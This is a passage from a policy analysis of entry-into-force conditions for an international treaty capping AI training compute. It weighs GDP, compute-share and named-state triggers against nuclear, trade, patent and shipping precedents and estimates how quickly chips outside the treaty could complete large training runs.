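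An AI treaty could borrow this design. Cloud companies and developers would sign a technical agreement on inspections and reporting, and their computing power would count once the responsible state had ratified. Inspectors could then deal directly with the people who run the machines. But each company could also delay its own government by refusing to sign, unless domestic law required it to.

The United States has already tried dealing with companies separately. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These six include the leading chip designer and the developer or parent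 company of all five entries in Epoch AI's user data. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of computing power, are not among them.

The accord shows that a government can get promises from the main developers in a few months, without a Senate vote. But it does not cap training runs, and the developers made their promises only to Washington. If one of them broke its promises, China would have no legal complaint against anyone, whereas under a treaty it could hold the United States responsible for failing to enforce the limits.

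## Would a trigger weighted by computing power do better?

With an 85 percent threshold, a trigger weighted by computing power would give the United States a veto and China none. It would also let the treaty start with 15 percent of the world's AI chips outside it. In principle, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day.

### Vetoes by location and by ownership

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power is located in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for everyone else. The previous section described the limits of these estimates. The table shows how five thresholds would work with these shares.

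| Threshold (percent) | Who has a veto | The US alone (72) | The US and China (82) | Everyone except China (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | US | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 67 | US | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 75 | US | Too little | Enough | Enough |
| 85 | US | Too little | Too little | Enough |
| 91 | US, China | Too little | Too little | Too little |

All other countries together hold only 28 percent of computing power, so the United States has a veto at any threshold above that. It can also alone meet any threshold up to 72 percent. Between those two figures, no other country's computing power affects whether the threshold is met, though a condition on the number of countries could still require more ratifications.

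With an 85 percent threshold, the United States would need another 13 points from other countries. China has only 10, so the two countries that Scher and colleagues call essential could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. The remaining countries have 18, so they and the United States could do it without China. But if China refused to join, any other country with more than 5 percent of the total could block the treaty.

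GDP at market exchange rates does better on this point, since the same threshold gives China a veto too. Under a computing-power trigger, China gets a veto only if the threshold is above about 90 percent. At 91 percent both countries would have a veto, as would any other country with more than 9 percent. But the estimate of China's share, about 10 percent, is too rough for such a narrow margin. If the true share were 9 percent, the treaty could take effect without China.

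Crediting chips to their owners' home countries weakens China's position further. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's computing power, so the United States keeps its veto at every threshold in the table. Chinese companies legally own just over 5 percent, so China would have a veto only if the threshold were nearly 95 percent. Adding smuggled chips to China's total lowers the threshold it would need to about 91 percent. Counting chips regardless of speed lowers it to 82 percent, which would give China a veto at 85 percent. China would want to know how the treaty counted chips before agreeing to any percentage.

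### A stock that keeps growing

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in use if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six. The estimate covers only the five largest chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that have worn out.

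The total is now much larger. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, which implies that the total rose from the 12 million sold by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that pace through 2026, the total will pass 50 million by the end of December.

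Such fast growth makes it hard to choose a reference date. The TPP could fix its base year at 2013 because GDP shares move slowly. If the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost seven times as large after two years. Shares fixed at signature would then be based on only about 15 percent of the chips in existence.

The United States could also give China a veto by approving chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has considered a US sale to China of three million H200s, Nvidia chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100. China's tenth of the mid-2026 stock is about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Another three million would raise its share to about 18 percent, enough to block a treaty with an 85 percent threshold.

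### What the chips outside could do

Outside capacity is the computing power of states that have not joined the treaty. Suppose it is 1 percent of the end-2025 stock, or 200,000 H100-equivalents, and that the chips work at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed:

200,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 12,600 seconds, or 3.5 hours

10²⁶ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days

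The next table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column uses the mid-2026 stock of 31 million.

| Share outside (percent) | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ with the mid-2026 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 35 hours | 146 days | 94 days |
| 1 | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 9 days |
| 10 | 2 million | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 23 hours |
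| 15 | 3 million | 14 minutes | 23 hours | 15 hours |

An 85 percent condition would let the treaty take effect in the situation shown in the table's last row. Even if the treaty covered 99 percent of the world's chips, outsiders with the other 1 percent of the mid-2026 stock could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in an afternoon. In about three months, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra.

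All these times are valid only if the chips can work together as one cluster, which is unrealistic today for 15 percent of the stock. The largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with a smaller Chinese site. Three million chips would therefore have to be spread over several sites, probably in several countries. Assuming a single cluster is much safer for 1 percent of the stock. Colossus 1 alone had 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

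Scattering the chips would help enforce a high ceiling on training compute much more than a low one. If 200,000 chips were split among a hundred unconnected sites of 2,000 each, every site would need about four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 15 days to reach 10²⁴.

The chips would also have to be free for the run. Many are used to rank posts, choose advertisements or answer customers' questions, and their owners would lose the income from that work. This might deter a company, but a government that wanted a powerful model could requisition the chips. The other uncertainties matter less. If only 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 18 days instead of 15. If developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, the run would take about a week.

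### Thresholds for a cap and for weaker duties

The threshold for a cap has to exceed 1 − *m*, where *m* is the smallest share of computing power with which an outsider could undo the treaty's benefit. Suppose this takes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which was enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. To finish such a run in thirty days at 40 percent utilization, an outsider would need about 97,500 H100-equivalents, or 0.3 percent of the mid-2026 stock, so the threshold would have to be above 99.7 percent. An outsider willing to wait a year would need only 8,000, and the threshold would rise to 99.97 percent.

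The necessary share will also shrink almost eightfold each year if the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three a year. At that rate, it would fall from 0.3 percent to 0.04 percent in one year.

In defending their plan to track down existing chips, Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion of the total. Percentages are therefore misleading here, because 1 percent of a small stock may be harmless while the same share of a stock ten times as large may be enough for a frontier model.

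Drafters could therefore use a fixed number, with the treaty entering into force once the states outside it held, say, fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents in total. This threshold would keep its meaning as the world's stock of chips grew, though the drafters would still have to lower it as algorithms improved. But any state with 100,000 H100-equivalents could block the treaty by staying out, and that many H100s cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. A government could buy a veto unless the treaty counted chips on a date before the negotiations began. The condition would also hardly be weighted, since it would require nearly every state with a large data center to join.

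A treaty that only required developers to report large training runs could still work with much more computing power outside its member states. If members held 75 percent of the world's computing power, governments would learn about most of the largest runs, and the lack of reports from other countries would not make those reports less useful. Reporting also requires little of developers, so those in member states would lose little to competitors elsewhere.

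Safety standards fall between reporting and a cap. If a member's laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities and protects them from theft, fewer dangerous models reach the public, whatever others do. But testing takes time and money, and outsiders who skip it could undercut the members' companies, so more demanding standards need a higher share.

For either kind of treaty, 75 percent would be a more sensible threshold than 55 or 67, because the United States could meet those by itself. To reach 75 percent, it would need 3 more points from China or other countries. Also requiring perhaps ten ratifications would keep the treaty from starting as a deal between two or three governments. The United States would still have a veto. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full ban, so negotiators could set a modest threshold for the first stage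 and a higher one for the last.

### Controlling the supply of chips

A coalition that controls the chip supply might not need every country to join. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, makes this argument in reply to critics who say a halt would fail because some countries would refuse. Even a reckless project outside the treaty would need advanced chips, which very few companies can make.

American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. If these companies' home governments stopped sales to countries outside the treaty, those countries' stocks would shrink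 as their chips wore out. They could still rent computing power in member states, but inspectors there would check what they used it for.

MIRI also proposes other forms of pressure. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty and forbid their citizens to help with prohibited research anywhere. They would also help newcomers with the costs of monitoring.

Supply control would do much to stop a country with few chips from acquiring many, but it is much less effective against one that already has them. AI chips last for several years, and a state with 200,000 H100-equivalents that lost half of them would still need only 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under ordinary export controls, a country's existing chips matter less over time because its rivals keep building better models. A treaty that halts its members' progress would remove that effect and give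 a country outside the treaty time to catch up. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

Smugglers also evade export controls. Epoch AI believes they had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days. Including China in the coalition would close the largest known destination for smuggled chips. Otherwise, members would have to enforce export controls much better than the United States has so far.

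A trigger weighted by computing power might not bring in the countries that MIRI's plan relies on. It would count chips by where they are or who owns them, so making chipmaking machines at ASML would not add to the Netherlands' share, nor would making memory add to South Korea's. The United States and a group of countries that host chips could reach 85 percent while a country that makes an essential component stayed out and sold it to anyone.

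### China's own chips

MIRI assumes that the United States and China are both members. If China stayed out, it would be the only outsider with a substantial chip industry of its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

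Much of that production relies on foreign parts. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile that Chinese companies built before the United States tightened its controls in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. About 240,000 of the year's chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories could supply. American controls also keep China's best chip factory, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, so Nvidia's chips have about twice as many transistors in the same area as SMIC's.

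Supply control keeps Huawei far behind Nvidia. The next table shows whether it would also enforce a cap. The last column gives how long one year's output of chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent utilization.

| Huawei's annual output | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 120,000 | 24 days |
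| 2026, all chips | 880,000 | 3 days |
| 2028, chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | About 1 million | 3 days |
| 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 4 to 6 hours |

The third row, a million H100-equivalents, is ten times what an outsider needs to complete the run in a month. It is only about 1 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so export controls would look successful if judged by share.

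These times are probably too short for Huawei, whose software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips may spend more time idle. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. However, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Huawei's chips reached only 20 percent of their rated speed, every time in the table would double, and the longest would still be under two months.

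China also has a suitable site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia where Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s are in operation. If they could all work on one job at 40 percent utilization, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days. The site appears to use older Huawei chips, many of which contain processors made by TSMC, so it is limited evidence that China can do without foreign chipmakers. But China would keep those chips if it stayed out of a treaty.

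China would not have to rely on Huawei either. It already had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including legal and smuggled Nvidia chips. The coalition would also have to keep its own companies from supplying more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

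MIRI's reply is therefore fairly convincing about most outsiders but not about China. If China joined, no country outside the treaty could produce advanced chips in quantity, and the coalition could concentrate on finding and monitoring existing chips. But an 85 percent trigger weighted by computing power could let the treaty take effect without China, and China is where controlling the chip supply would be least effective at enforcing a cap.

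## Should the treaty name the states it needs instead?

Drafters who worry that a treaty might enter into force without China can require China's ratification by name. Naming states avoids measuring GDP or counting chips, but it gives every named state a veto over entry into force, and the state keeps that veto however much its importance changes. Negotiators of three earlier treaties each identified the states they needed in a different way.

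### Three depositaries and forty others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. Under Article IX, the treaty would enter into force once its depositary governments and forty other signatories had ratified it, according to the English text in East Germany's official gazette, *Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 9* (1969). The depositaries were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, so the clause identified three nuclear powers by their administrative role. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970).

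Article IX also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China met that definition too, but the treaty could start without them, and neither joined until 1992. If the NPT had required all five nuclear-weapon states to join before it could start, and France and China had still waited until 1992, it would have started 22 years later.

The entry-into-force clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty named only states that already wanted the treaty. The other forty could be any signatories, so the clause did nothing to bring in the countries most likely to build a bomb next. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons. The treaty also recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967, so India would have to give up its arsenal to join.

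### Forty-four names

In 1996 the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) made its entry into force depend on particular states. Britain, Russia, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted the ban to take effect only after all eight states thought able to test a weapon (the five recognized nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan) had joined. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a disarmament group's account of the talks, describes several attempts to write a condition that covered the eight without naming them.

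Iran suggested that ratification by any 65 of the 68 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors should be enough. Other delegates pointed out that the missing three could well be nuclear-armed. Britain suggested requiring every country on the list that had made no binding promise to forgo nuclear weapons, which meant exactly the eight. India, China and Israel objected that this singled them out. Britain then proposed requiring the 37 countries due to provide the main seismic stations or radiation laboratories for the treaty's monitoring network, and India responded by withdrawing its facilities.

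The final formula combined membership of the Conference on Disarmament with the reactor lists, which India could not leave so easily. *Annex 1 to the Treaty*, an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, explains that the cutoff date for membership was 18 June 1996, the day after the Conference had decided to admit Israel. It also explains that a further criterion, participation in that year's session, kept Yugoslavia off the list, because including it might have implied recognition of the government in Belgrade as the old federation's successor. Taiwan would pose a similar problem for any list of states in an AI treaty.

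Thirty years later, the CTBT is still not in force. According to CTBTO (2026), the organization preparing to run it, 179 states had ratified the treaty by July 2026. Nine of the 44 had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not even signed it.

A list of only the original eight states that the formula was built to catch would have failed too, because just two of them, Britain and France, have ratified. The 36 countries added to those eight have caused little of the trouble, since all but Egypt, Iran and North Korea have ratified.

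The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* finds that its prospects for approval have not improved since 2010. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, notes that Russia cited the US failure to ratify as its reason. A state on the list can therefore use another's refusal to justify its own.

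In June 1996 the chair of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a way around a refusal. If some required states still hadn't ratified after five years, the treaty could start without them once 75 states had ratified. Any of those 75 could first ask for a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. Russia and Britain rejected the plan. The final text provides only for conferences on how to speed up ratification, which some delegates called "handwringing" conferences. The states that have ratified can't shorten the list either, because the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force.

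Another idea was to require only a percentage of the listed states. Two-thirds of the 44 would have been thirty states. Chile became the thirtieth to ratify on 12 July 2000, less than four years after the treaty opened for signature, based on the ratification dates in the *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) of the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT. A two-thirds rule might have bound Britain, France and Russia by early 2001, but not the United States, China, India, Israel or Pakistan. But Russia, which had insisted on the strict list, ratified less than two weeks before Chile. It might have waited if ratifying had brought it closer to being bound without the others.

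### A ranking in place of names

The Unified Patent Court hears patent cases for a group of European Union countries, so that companies don't have to sue in each one. To enter into force, Article 89 of the *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (European Patent Office, 2013) required thirteen ratifications, including those of the three member states where the most European patents had effect in 2012, the year before signature. Those states were Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

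Britain ratified in April 2018, almost two years after voting to leave the EU. This brought the total to sixteen ratifications, according to Agence Europe's *United Kingdom ratifies agreement on Unified Patent Court*, and left Germany as the only one of the big three yet to ratify. Britain withdrew its ratification on 20 July 2020. The minister responsible, Solloway (2020), announced the withdrawal in a written statement to Parliament. One aim was to help the agreement enter into force in an orderly way for the other states, in a passage that the law firm HSF Kramer's *UK's exit from the UPC now final* (2020) quotes.

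Lawyers were unsure whether the agreement could still enter into force. Casalonga's *Official withdrawal of the UK from the UPCA* (2020), a note from a French patent firm, predicted that governments would have to amend it first. They left Article 89 as it was. Britain had ceased to be a member state in January 2020, and Italy, which had already ratified, ranked third for patents among the remaining members. Germany ratified on 17 February 2023, and the Kluwer Patent blogger's *BREAKING NEWS* (2023) reported that the agreement would therefore take effect on 1 June.

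If Article 89 had named the United Kingdom, the remaining states would probably have needed a new text, as the TPP countries did after the American withdrawal. They avoided this because Article 89 used a ranking, but a state that stayed in the group could still delay entry into force. Challenges in Germany's constitutional court held up German ratification for years, and the agreement took more than ten years to enter into force.

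### What a list would do in an AI treaty

Naming China in the entry-into-force clause would give it a veto however the treaty counts chips. Under a condition weighted by computing power, whether China has a veto depends on the counting method, which can put its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 to 18 percent.

A treaty that doesn't name the states it needs can enter into force without them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only fifty ratifications, from any states, and has been in force since 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined it or were in the process of joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them.

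India objected in 1996 that the list put pressure on a state that did not want the treaty. The United States and China may mind this less, since each would want the other listed and could hardly object to being listed itself. A Gulf state or India might well object as India did then.

Each additional name also makes failure more likely. If every listed state had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all *n* of them would do so is

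0.95ⁿ

If each named state independently has a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them ratify is 90 percent for two states, 36 percent for twenty and about 10 percent for 44. These figures are only a rough guide because real decisions are not independent, as Russia showed when it withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. Twenty is a realistic number for an AI treaty that names every state hosting at least 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent between them, so at most eighteen of them could qualify, for a total of twenty.

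Lists also go out of date. The United Arab Emirates is not among the CTBT's 44 states, because it was not a member of the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. It has since built four power reactors, but the treaty can still enter into force without its ratification. The omission did no harm, because the Emirates ratified anyway. In AI, a similar omission could matter within a few years, since a country with cheap electricity and a willing supplier can go from almost no computing power to a frontier cluster in less time than many treaties take to enter into force.

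As a possible compromise, a clause could use a ranking and require "the two states that host the most AI computing power" on a fixed date, which today would mean the United States and China under any plausible counting rule. The wording matters, because if the clause said "the two signatories" and China did not sign, second place would pass to another country, as Britain's place passed to Italy, and the treaty could start without China.

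### Five draft triggers

The clauses below are examples written for this reference. Each begins "This treaty shall enter into force 60 days after". A state's computing power means the computing power located in its territory.

| Draft | Condition |
|---|---|
| GDP | all signatories have ratified or, once two years have passed since signature, at least six signatories with 85 percent of the signatories' combined GDP have ratified |
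| Compute | states with at least 85 percent of the world's AI computing power have ratified |
| Two names and a count | the United States, China and at least four other states have ratified |
| Two names and a share | the United States and China have ratified, and all ratifying states together have at least 90 percent of the world's AI computing power |
| Outside limit | the first day on which no state that has not ratified hosts more than 100,000 H100-equivalents |

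The table compares them on the assumption that every country signs, which makes the GDP base the whole world. In the first three cases, every state but one ratifies. In the fourth, only the United States and China do. Each percentage is the ratifying states' combined share. GDP is measured at market exchange rates, and the compute figures use Epoch AI's shares by location, which are 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China. The Gulf host is an invented state with half a percent of world GDP and 1 percent of computing power, or about 310,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

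| Draft | US stays out | China stays out | Gulf host stays out | Only the US and China join | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | No start (74.5) | No start (83.2) | Starts (99.5) | No start (42.3) | Long delay after the US and China have joined |
| Compute | No start (28) | Starts (90) | Starts (99) | No start (82) | A treaty without China |
| Two names and a count | No start | No start | Starts | No start (four states short) | Much of the other computing power left outside |
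| Two names and a share | No start | No start | Starts (99) | No start (82) | Disputes over whose chips count |
| Outside limit | No start | No start | No start | No start | A treaty that never starts |

The GDP draft only narrowly prevents the treaty from starting without both leading AI powers, the United States and China. If China stays out, the other countries fall just 1.8 percentage points short, and if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, the treaty could start without the United States. In the fourth case, where both have ratified, the treaty would still need another 42.7 percent of world GDP, much of it from countries with no frontier developer. American and Chinese companies would keep training frontier models while their governments waited for dozens of other parliaments to ratify.

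The compute draft fails in the most important case, because the treaty could enter into force without China and bind American developers but not their main competitors.

Naming the two countries prevents this, whatever happens to exchange rates or chip exports. The count adds less than it seems to, because Andorra, Iceland, Monaco and San Marino could supply the four missing ratifications. The treaty would then begin with almost 18 percent of the world's computing power outside it, or more than 5 million H100-equivalents based on the mid-2026 stock. A new AI power could also stay out without delaying the treaty's entry into force.

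The fourth draft replaces the count with a share, which small states can't fill. Once the United States and China have ratified, the treaty needs another 8 points from countries that hold 18 between them, and none of those countries is likely to have a veto. But the drafters would again have to decide who gets credit for rented chips and foreign-owned data centers, and they would have to choose the base date carefully. The American share was rising in the first half of 2026, and if the two countries together reached 90 percent by the base date, they could meet the condition alone.

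Only the outside limit prevents the treaty from entering into force without the Gulf host, but it also gives a veto to every other state above the limit. It could also leave more computing capacity outside the treaty than it appears to, because ten outsiders with 90,000 H100-equivalents each would all pass the test while holding 900,000 between them. Someone would also have to measure the capacity of states that had not agreed to inspections.

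The other four drafts miss the Gulf host, but that may be a tolerable fault. Its 310,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in nine days. However, the host would depend on American chips and probably on American cloud companies, and a United States bound by the treaty could order those companies to stop serving forbidden runs. Nobody has comparable control over China's chips, so China's ratification is much harder to replace. By this reasoning, a state belongs on the list if the other members can't restrain it from outside, and for now that mainly means the United States and China.

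Of the five, two names and a share looks the most promising for a cap on training. The treaty could still stall if both named countries ratified and too few others followed. Ramaker's rejected proposal suggests a remedy. If the ratifying states' share were still below 90 percent two years after both had ratified, those states could vote to start anyway. Both named countries would still have to ratify, so neither could be bound without the other. A member could put off its own obligations until the share reached 90 percent, an option Ramaker had included to meet concerns from Pakistan and Egypt.

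## What happens before the threshold is met, and if it is later lost?

Governments may need years to meet an entry-into-force condition, while a training run takes weeks or months. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could perform roughly 4.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 40 percent of its chips' rated speed. In a two-year window like the TPP's, it could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about thirty times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. Even the usual 60 days between the last necessary ratification and entry into force would allow a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

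### What a signature forbids

Signatories have some obligations before the threshold is met. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end this duty by making clear that it will not become a party, as the United States did with its letter about the TPP. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed", a phrase the convention doesn't define.

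*Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), by the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared the convention, explains that the duty needed some time limit because many treaties take very long to enter into force or never do. The commission also wanted the duty to begin as soon as a state agreed to negotiate. Governments left that out of the final text, so Article 18 doesn't restrict training during negotiations.

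Even after signature, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties probably wouldn't stop a developer's training run. It restricts what states do, and a company's training run is not normally an act of the state. A government that supplied the chips or ordered the run would be easier to accuse of a breach. Article 18 also covers only acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Developers have already completed runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one more would not prevent governments from limiting later ones. The argument would be stronger for a run that might produce superintelligence, since a treaty to prevent superintelligence has no purpose left once somebody has built it, but nobody can say in advance which run that would be.

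The treaty also would not normally apply to a training run that finished before it took effect. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to earlier acts unless the parties intended otherwise. Drafters could state such an intention by providing, for example, that once the treaty is in force, no one may use a model trained above the ceiling after the date of signature. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states had a similar effect. It fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so a state that first tested a weapon after the cutoff could not gain that status.

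A backdated rule would make it risky to rush a training run before the treaty took effect. But it wouldn't deter a developer that expected the treaty to fail, and it wouldn't protect against a model that was dangerous as soon as it existed.

### Applying the limits early

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force if the text says so or the negotiating states agree in some other way. States applied GATT this way for 47 years. If an AI treaty applied its ceiling provisionally from signature, governments would have to enforce it at once, and a developer could not lawfully finish a training run above the ceiling while parliaments debated ratification.

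Article 25 doesn't give a government any authority over private companies that it lacks under domestic law, so some signatories would have to pass legislation before applying the treaty provisionally. Unless the treaty sets another rule, a state can also end provisional application without a notice period by telling the other states that it does not intend to become a party.

A harder problem is that provisional application removes some of the protection the threshold is meant to give. The United States might sign on the understanding that nothing binds it until China ratifies, then have to hold back its developers while China delays. The drafters could avoid this by starting provisional application only once both governments have formally accepted it.

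They could also limit it to a few duties. One would be a standstill, which would bar anyone from training a model with more computation than the largest run completed before signature. Developers could continue their present work but would forgo the next increase in scale. Another duty would require each signatory to declare its chips. Inspectors will need these declarations later, and a condition weighted by computing power would depend on them from the start. Both duties are less demanding than the full ceiling, so governments are more likely to accept them before ratification.

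### A count that moved with the ships

If a condition is weighted, negotiators also have to decide whether the weights should stay fixed while states ratify. The TPP used GDP for 2013, however long ratification took. The Ballast Water Management Convention, adopted at the IMO in 2004, used the current size of merchant fleets, so its weights changed over time.

Ships take on ballast water for stability and release it elsewhere, along with whatever is living in it. Zebra mussels from the Black Sea reached western Europe and North America this way and blocked water pipes there. The convention requires ships to manage this water, and most need an onboard treatment system to do so. It was to take effect twelve months after at least 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it.

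By late 2015 more than enough states had ratified the convention, but it was unclear whether their fleets had enough tonnage. Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified that November, bringing the number to 47. IMO (2015) reported that tonnage figures compiled in December showed the 35 percent condition might have been met "by a very small margin". But some of the data were unverified, and since June some parties had gained tonnage and others had lost it. The IMO's Secretary-General asked the company that supplied the data to check the figures as they stood when the three countries ratified. If the total was high enough, the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016.

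The threshold had not been met. In January the IMO announced that the 47 states had at most 34.56 percent. The completed recount put their share at 34.35 percent, according to *Ballast Water Management*, an article by the shipping consultant Mouawad (2016). Mouawad expected Belgium to bring the total to 34.95 percent, because large new tankers had recently joined its register and raised its share from 0.43 to perhaps 0.6 percent.

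| 2016 | Event | Parties | Share of world tonnage (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Recount completed | 47 | 34.35 |
| March | Belgium and Fiji join | 49 | 34.82 |
| June | Peru joins | 51 | 34.87 |
| 8 September | Finland joins | 52 | 35.14 |

*Ballast Water Management Convention edges closer* (2016) reports that the classification society Lloyd's Register estimated in March that the total would still be 0.04 points short of the threshold if Finland joined, which implies a Finnish share of about 0.14 percent. When Finland joined in September, the total was 0.27 points higher than in June (IMO 2016). If Lloyd's Register was right about Finland's fleet, about half of that rise came from ships changing registers or from other changes in the world's fleet. The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017, thirteen years after its adoption.

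The moving count had the clear merit of measuring the fleets that the convention would govern. But for ten months shipowners couldn't tell whether the deadline was a year away or much further off, while the IMO encouraged them to install equipment anyway. The twelve-month delay gave them some protection once the date was settled. An AI treaty could hardly allow developers that long, given how much they could train in the meantime.

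### Frozen and updated shares of computing power

Merchant fleets change slowly compared with AI hardware. At the pace given in Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026), a doubling about every nine months, the computing power sold each quarter would grow over two years by a factor of

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull between generations of chips.

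If growth had always been this fast, companies would buy about 535 units of computing power in the two years after signature for every 100 sold by that date. The table starts with Epoch AI's shares by location and adds an invented Gulf host with 1 percent. The division of the new chips is also invented.

| | Share at signature (percent) | Share of the new chips (percent) | Share two years later (percent) |
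|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 60 | 62 |
| China | 10 | 20 | 18 |
| Gulf host | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 17 | 10 | 11 |

If each state's share of computing power were frozen at signature, the treaty could meet an 85 percent condition without China and the Gulf host, because the other states held 89 percent at that point. By the time it took effect, their actual share would be only 73 percent. Projecting from the mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, China and the Gulf host would then hold more than 50 million, about as much as the whole world is likely to have at the end of 2026. Freezing GDP shares in the TPP protected Japan's veto from a weak yen, but freezing shares of computing power would mostly hide how many chips the treaty had missed.

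An updated table would give China a veto in this example, but it would also reward governments for adding chips. If every other country's stock grew 6.3-fold, China would have to match that growth to keep its 10 percent share, and would need about ten times its original stock to pass 15 percent. If it bought no chips while it waited, its share would fall below 2 percent. A government that slowed down before the treaty required it would therefore lose influence over when the treaty took effect.

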